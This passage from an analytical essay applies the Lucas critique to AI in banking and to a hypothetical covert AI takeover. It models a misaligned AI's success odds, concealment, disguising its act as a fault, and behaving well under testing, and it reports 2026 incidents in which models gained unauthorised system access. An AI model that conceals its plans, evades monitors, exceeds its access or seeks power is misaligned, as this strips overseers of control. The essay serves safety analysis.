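Asking an AI the same question many times would measure this uncertainty, but only for one investor. Suppose each of ten investors withdraws in half of the simulated runs, and the fund fails if at least seven withdraw. If they decide independently, the fund fails about 17% of the time. If they all use the same model and respond to the same signal, they may all withdraw in the same runs, in which case the fund fails half the time. Questioning the simulated investors separately would give the same answers in both cases, so the authority would have to simulate them together.

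The answers would also go out of date. Danielsson notes that if the AIs keep learning, each one's trades can become training signals for the others. In a severe crisis, people may also overrule the AI. Danielsson and Uthemann say nobody can predict how future politicians, bank chiefs and central-bank governors will act. A bank's AI could therefore report its own policy accurately without being able to predict what the bank's chief executive would do.

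### What the questions give away

Asking about a behaviour can also change it. Suppose banks see a 1% chance that the central bank is about to let a certain lender fail. They think there is a 90% chance it would ask about that lender if it had such a plan, and a 5% chance if it did not. If it does ask, they should raise their estimate to about 15%. If the failure would cause a crisis, a bank with the 10% threshold from the earlier example would run because of the question alone.

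The authority could avoid this by asking about every lender every night, whatever it was planning, so that its questions revealed nothing about its intentions. A supervisor with legal access to the banks could do this easily, but an actor without such access would have to explain why it was asking.

Another solution is to announce the plan. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to set up lending facilities that start automatically when markets reach a published trigger. They expect AI to compress crises from days or weeks into minutes or hours, which would leave no time for a committee to interpret new data and correct a mistake. In the ten-bank example, only two banks would sell if the authority made a believable promise to stop prices falling by more than 7%. But banks might take more risks if they had this protection. The promise would also be a new policy rule, so the authority would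 have to question the AIs again with it included. Danielsson and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a supervisor with precise, visible objectives is easier to exploit. Publishing the trigger creates some of that danger in return for a faster response.

Other economists prefer to reduce the risks directly. In a policy note for SUERF, a European finance forum, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) recommend combining competition and consumer protection policies with changes to financial regulation. They worry about too few AI suppliers and too much trust in similar models. A more varied set of AIs might be less likely to join a run at the same time, and would reduce the harm if the supervisor predicted some of them wrongly.

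### When people hand decisions to agents

Banks' treasury departments, which manage their cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking, according to Danielsson. Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, report in Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* that some institutional investors are starting to use systems that invest without human oversight. They warn that it is very hard to predict from historical data how such systems will behave in extreme conditions.

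A planner that can obtain a working copy of such a system depends less on historical data. A language model can only imitate a depositor, but a copy of the agent that controls the depositor's account is the same system that would respond in a real outage. The planner can simulate a morning when every card fails, record what the copy does, then reset it and repeat the test a thousand times. The copy remembers nothing of earlier trials, whereas the public would remember a series of real outages. In Lucas's notation, the planner can measure θ(λ) for a λ that nobody has tried. This weakens premise 1, that the response model comes from behaviour under the old rules.

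But the copy needs the same instructions and account details as the customer's AI, as well as the same underlying model. Two customers might use the same AI, one telling it to earn the most interest and the other telling it to leave at the first sign of trouble. A planner without this information would have to guess how many customers of each kind there were. The planner would also have to simulate how the agents react to one another.

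Owners can also take back control from their agents. Suppose agents manage 90% of a bank's deposits, and sampling correctly predicts that they will withdraw 2% of all deposits in the first hour. If the owners of a tenth of the managed money override their agents and half of them withdraw everything, roughly another 4.5% of deposits leaves. Total withdrawals are then more than three times the forecast.

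Sampling should therefore predict the first few minutes best. Danielsson points out that a bank's AI might act before its chief executive could answer a call from the central bank. After those first minutes, the forecast depends increasingly on when owners stop trusting their agents, which can't be learned by sampling the agents. Records of ordinary days would be of little help, since most owners have no reason to intervene until something extraordinary happens.

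## A covert bid for power by an AI

The last case is hypothetical. A misaligned AI secretly prepares to take control of something people depend on. At some point it has to act openly, and for a while afterwards people could still undo what it has done. Seizing twenty payment systems is one example, but the argument applies to any plan that follows these steps. Nobody has data on how people would respond to such an act or how such an AI would behave.

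### Doubts based on chaos

Most of the published arguments against such a plan have little to do with the Lucas critique. Barak and Edelman argue that the world, unlike a chess game, cannot be reset. They also argue that a forecaster's error grows with distance into the future until it is as large as that of a simple rule of thumb, and that greater intelligence doesn't help beyond that point.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of large firms about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They infer that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the kind of skill AI is likely to excel at. But the scores show who gets these jobs, which is weak evidence about how well an exceptionally intelligent mayor would do.

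*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates the problem of chaos with an equation in which each second's value depends on the one before:

x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9

If a forecaster measures the starting value to within one ten-billionth, the forecast stays usable for about 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends this to only 74 seconds, because the error grows by roughly three quarters every second.

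The Lucas critique concerns a change in the equation itself. Suppose the forecaster's own action changes the 1.9 to 1.5. Starting from 0.5, the old equation predicts −1.65 after one second, but the true value is −1.25. Someone who understood why the constant changed could have made the right forecast, but a perfect measurement of the starting value would not have helped.

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson of the research group AI Impacts describe chaotic systems in which even the statistics change unpredictably, so a forecaster cannot rely on averages. This could look like a change of regime, but it can happen without anyone's beliefs or incentives changing.

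In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that randomness gives some tasks a high "irreducible error", and that people already perform close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Limits like these affect everyone, including the people trying to stop the AI, so a small advantage may be enough to win. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* accepts that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

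### Doubts closer to Lucas's

None of these writers bases the argument on Lucas's paper, but two other essays make similar points. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) considers how the world might look if even a very capable AI had little room to outperform people. Human behaviour would not be easy to predict or manipulate far beyond what anyone had already explored, and "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses". Lucas likewise argues that a model fits only familiar conditions and that people adjust to whoever is using it. Grace offers this world as a possibility, but guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement above human level.

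Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that for most tasks the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps involved. A simulation can't supply the missing data if it depends on what people will choose, because nobody knows their preferences until they act. Reed compares an AI leaving its data centre to himself playing a twelve-hour board game, where the plans he spent weeks preparing are useless within about five minutes.

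Most of this concerns missing data, which is premise 1 of the objection. In a footnote, Reed credits Herbie Bradley with a point closer to premises 2 and 3, that the tasks in an economy may shift in response to the deployment of AI. A model trained on last year's work would then be out of date partly because of what it had done.

Reed also considers the reply that an AI could learn as it went along. He doubts that researchers working in isolation could perfect a method for learning this way, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on. But his argument is mainly about AI that develops inside a data centre, and he expects AI deployed throughout the economy to gain the missing skills. Such an AI could get a lot of practice at negotiating, managing and persuading, but it would get none at openly taking power unless it had already tried and failed.

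### Forecasting and persuasion since those doubts

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events are already refuting both of their predictions. According to its summary of work by the Forecasting Research Institute, language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters. The institute's latest projection was that the models would catch up by mid-2027.

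Better forecasting scores would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had set the limit too low, but would not resolve the Lucas critique, because forecasting tests mostly cover events that the forecaster has no part in causing. An AI could predict elections better than anyone and still misjudge how voters would respond to an AI that had taken over their banks.

Barak and Edelman were sceptical about manipulation too, saying that intelligence is of limited help in getting a dog to give up a bone. As a general claim, that doubt is out of date, because in 2026 experiments AI out-argued champion debaters and raised more for charity than professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower. They had already objected that getting someone to give a £20 bonus to charity shows little about whether AI could persuade them to do something dangerous, and the later donation trial involved only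 £1.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions deaths linked to conversations with chatbots. These deaths suggest that chatbots can do far more harm than in any experiment, but a handful of cases isn't enough to tell how often an AI would succeed if it set out to persuade a particular person. An AI acting covertly would also have to avoid obvious persuasion, and when a chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks, people's opinions barely changed.

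### Steering instead of forecasting

Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that an intelligent agent doesn't need to foresee everything. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that keep out whatever weather comes. One reader said chaotic systems can be steered, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. In the equation above, a push of one ten-billionth completely changes the outcome in less than a minute. But to choose the right push, the agent must either know the system's state and equation about as precisely as a forecaster would, or keep measuring and pushing.

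Another reader pointed out that other agents may also be steering the system. If they observe and react faster than the AI, they can cancel its push with much less intelligence than the AI needed to plan it, unless the push disables them. They can also base some decisions on random numbers that the AI can't influence. If the AI loses contact with a chaotic system, the system soon stops doing what the AI wanted.

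Steering also requires knowing which way people will respond. Suppose 100 people are queuing outside a bank, and an AI sends one reassuring message for every ten people in the queue. In ordinary times, each message prompts two people to leave, so the queue falls to 80 after one round and 64 after a second. If people have come to distrust the sender, each message might instead bring two more people, so the queue would grow to 120 after one round and 144 after a second. An AI watching the queue would probably stop after the first round. The mistake would matter much more if 20 extra people were enough to start a panic.

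A second reply is that an AI could keep to situations where people are predictable, as the expert pinball player does with the ball. Its actions would then resemble the modest interventions that central banks can assess with old data. This works best if the AI gains power gradually, through work that people willingly give it. Grace treats this as a separate route from rapid conquest. The Lucas critique is a much weaker objection to it, since the AI can observe how people adjust to each small change before making the next. But gradual change also gives people time to notice where it is leading, and in a sudden seizure of power the AI could, by definition, no longer rely on people being predictable.

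The most direct answer to the objection is for the AI to choose plans that depend on few human responses. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers imagined asking an AI for plans that don't rely on predicting anything unpredictable. If such a plan exists, premise 4 is false and the objection fails. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay made the related point that the AI needs only one strategy that works, so doubters would have to show that every possible strategy fails.

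In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the contest to playing a strong chess program, whose moves a person can't predict but to which they can be confident of losing. The comparison is fair if the AI's advantage doesn't depend on people behaving as expected. But people who are losing to an AI might change the rules or refuse to let it act, which chess players can't do.

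Grace observes that an individual's power comes largely from their place in society, including their rights, money and other people's trust. An AI would probably need people to give it access and equipment before it could manage without human help. The Lucas critique applies to this early part of its plan, even if the later part depends little on people.

### A plan with ten steps

Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the AI can observe each failure, correct its model and try once more with another 90% chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan works about 90% of the time.

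If one of the ten steps is a one-shot action with a 50% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed becomes 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or 46%. Even perfect correction of the other nine steps can't raise it above 50%.

| What happens when a step fails | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| The plan ends | 35% |
| The AI tries again, with a 90% chance | 90% |
| The AI tries again, but people have changed and the chance is 50% | 60% |
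| Half of all failures expose the plan and end it; otherwise the AI tries again, with a 90% chance | 57% |
| Half of all failures expose the plan and end it; otherwise the AI tries again, with a 50% chance | 46% |
| The AI tries again with a 90% chance, except at one step, which is a one-shot action with a 50% chance | 46% |

The third row is closest to Lucas's objection, because both people and the AI learn from the first attempt. The fourth row adds the danger that a failed step may reveal the secret plan, which government economists don't face when a tax policy fails. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working on the first attempt, there is a 65% chance that at least one first attempt fails.

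Some of these assumptions are unfavourable to the AI. If the steps succeed or fail together, because they all depend on the same understanding of people, the chance of success without retries could be as high as 90%. An AI might also have several plans. Two independent attempts, each with a 46% chance of success, would give it a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the first failure did not alert people.

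Cutting the plan from ten steps to three, including the one-shot action, raises the plan's chance of success only from 46% to 49%. Raising the one-shot action's chance of success from 50% to 90% would give the ten-step plan an 82% chance. The AI would therefore gain most from improving its forecast of the one response it cannot observe in advance.

### Before and after discovery

While the AI's plan stays hidden, its existing model of how people respond remains accurate, and it can refine that model with new data every day. But all those data describe people who are unaware of the plan, so even after a year of concealment the AI would have no observations of how people behave once they find out.

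Suppose the open act succeeds only if the technical part works and the public responds as the AI expects. Today the technical part has a 70% chance of working and the forecast of the public has a 50% chance of being right, so the act has a 35% chance of success. Six months of hidden preparation raise the technical part to 99% but leave the forecast at 50%, which gives about 50% overall. With a 5% risk of discovery each month, the AI has a 74% chance of staying hidden for all six. Its total chance of success is then 36%, hardly better than if it had acted at once.

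An AI could improve these odds by hiding its role even after it acted, for instance by making the event look like an ordinary fault. Lucas accepted that an actor can fool people some of the time. But the AI would then have to predict which explanation people would believe, and keep them believing it while engineers investigated.

Discovery would also change how people responded to ordinary events. Bank staff who learned that an AI had been forging instructions would doubt genuine ones, and might search months of old messages for more forgeries. The AI's predictions of routine behaviour could then become unreliable within an hour, even though they rest on far more data than its other predictions about people.

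The AI also might not know when this had happened. Investigators who found the plan early could keep it to themselves, continue signing documents as usual and prepare to cut off the AI's access. The AI's forecasts would remain accurate until they acted. Premise 5, that people's responses are observable, would fail because the investigators had a reason to hide theirs.

### What the defenders do not know

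The people trying to stop such an AI have the same difficulty with their model of it, which is based on how it behaved in training and testing. The AI had little chance of gaining power then and may have known that someone was watching. A real opportunity to gain power would change its incentives, and it would probably notice the difference.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers developers who train AI agents on narrow tasks under close supervision, then give them very broad powers to prevent a takeover. The developers can trust those agents only if the agents still follow instructions in conditions extremely different from training. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers must solve this problem on the first real attempt, because tests on an AI too weak to escape correction differ in the most important respect from deploying one that could escape it. Giving agents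 such powers could be a one-shot action for the defenders.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more optimistic. Image models recognise objects in ways that are partly alien to people, and can make mistakes that no person would, but they can still be reliable enough to use. The essay also finds it somewhat reassuring that current alignment methods, and machine learning in general, have carried over well to new situations. This is reasonable evidence about how AIs handle unfamiliar inputs, but weaker evidence about how they respond to new incentives, because an image model gains nothing by misclassifying an image.

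Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to make an AI prove itself in less critical work before they trust it with important decisions. That would catch an AI that was careless or took instructions too literally, but not one that behaved well because it was being tested. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address throughout an AI's use. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that control can sufficiently reduce the risk without alignment.

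*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an example of missing data. During limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It suspended access and used the failures to build new tests. This re-estimation by the defenders worked because the failures were visible and the company could still withdraw the model.

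Defenders can also choose methods that depend less on predicting the AI. Barak and Edelman compare three ways of dealing with bad actors: preventing the act, deterring it, and teaching people not to want it. A secure lock prevents a break-in whatever the burglar is thinking. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI tools could help people build much more software with mathematically proven security. Deterrence requires a model of how the AI will respond, because defenders have to know what it would regard as a loss.

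The defenders can test the AI by giving a copy of it an apparent opportunity to take power, but the AI can't test a government this way. The results may be misleading if the copy recognises that it is being tested, as with a supervisor's questions to a bank's AI.

### How quickly the rules changed in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence about how institutions respond when AI agents access systems without authorisation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), gained unauthorised access to outside systems after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Neither was a bid for power, but both gave developers and regulators a reason to change the rules.

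OpenAI disclosed the breach in July. On 18 August it announced tighter limits on network access and permissions, and acknowledged that its safety rules were out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

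Under the new procedures, OpenAI's monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The software inspects the model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

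Regulators moved more slowly. The European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August. By mid-October it had judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both companies for more information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during testing.

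| Response | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Pausing a run under OpenAI's new procedures | Up to an hour after detection |
| OpenAI announcing new safeguards | Weeks after it disclosed the breach |
| The AI Office requesting more information | About three months after that disclosure |
| The Commission opening formal investigations | Not yet, more than four months after that disclosure |

A model of how OpenAI responds, fitted to its behaviour in June, would have been out of date by the end of August. Anthropic's response would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's, although the incidents were similar enough for regulators to question both companies together. A plan that took a year would have to still work under rules that did not exist when it began.

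An AI that could finish within minutes would face only the rules already in force, which are easier to learn. It would also have to rely almost entirely on a single action, with no time to correct a bad forecast. The 2026 incidents are little help in predicting how people would respond in that case, because both companies were dealing with failed or unauthorised tests and could take weeks to decide what to change. If an AI openly seized something that millions of people needed that day, engineers and officials might disconnect systems without waiting for a procedure. Nobody has data on how many would do so or how soon.
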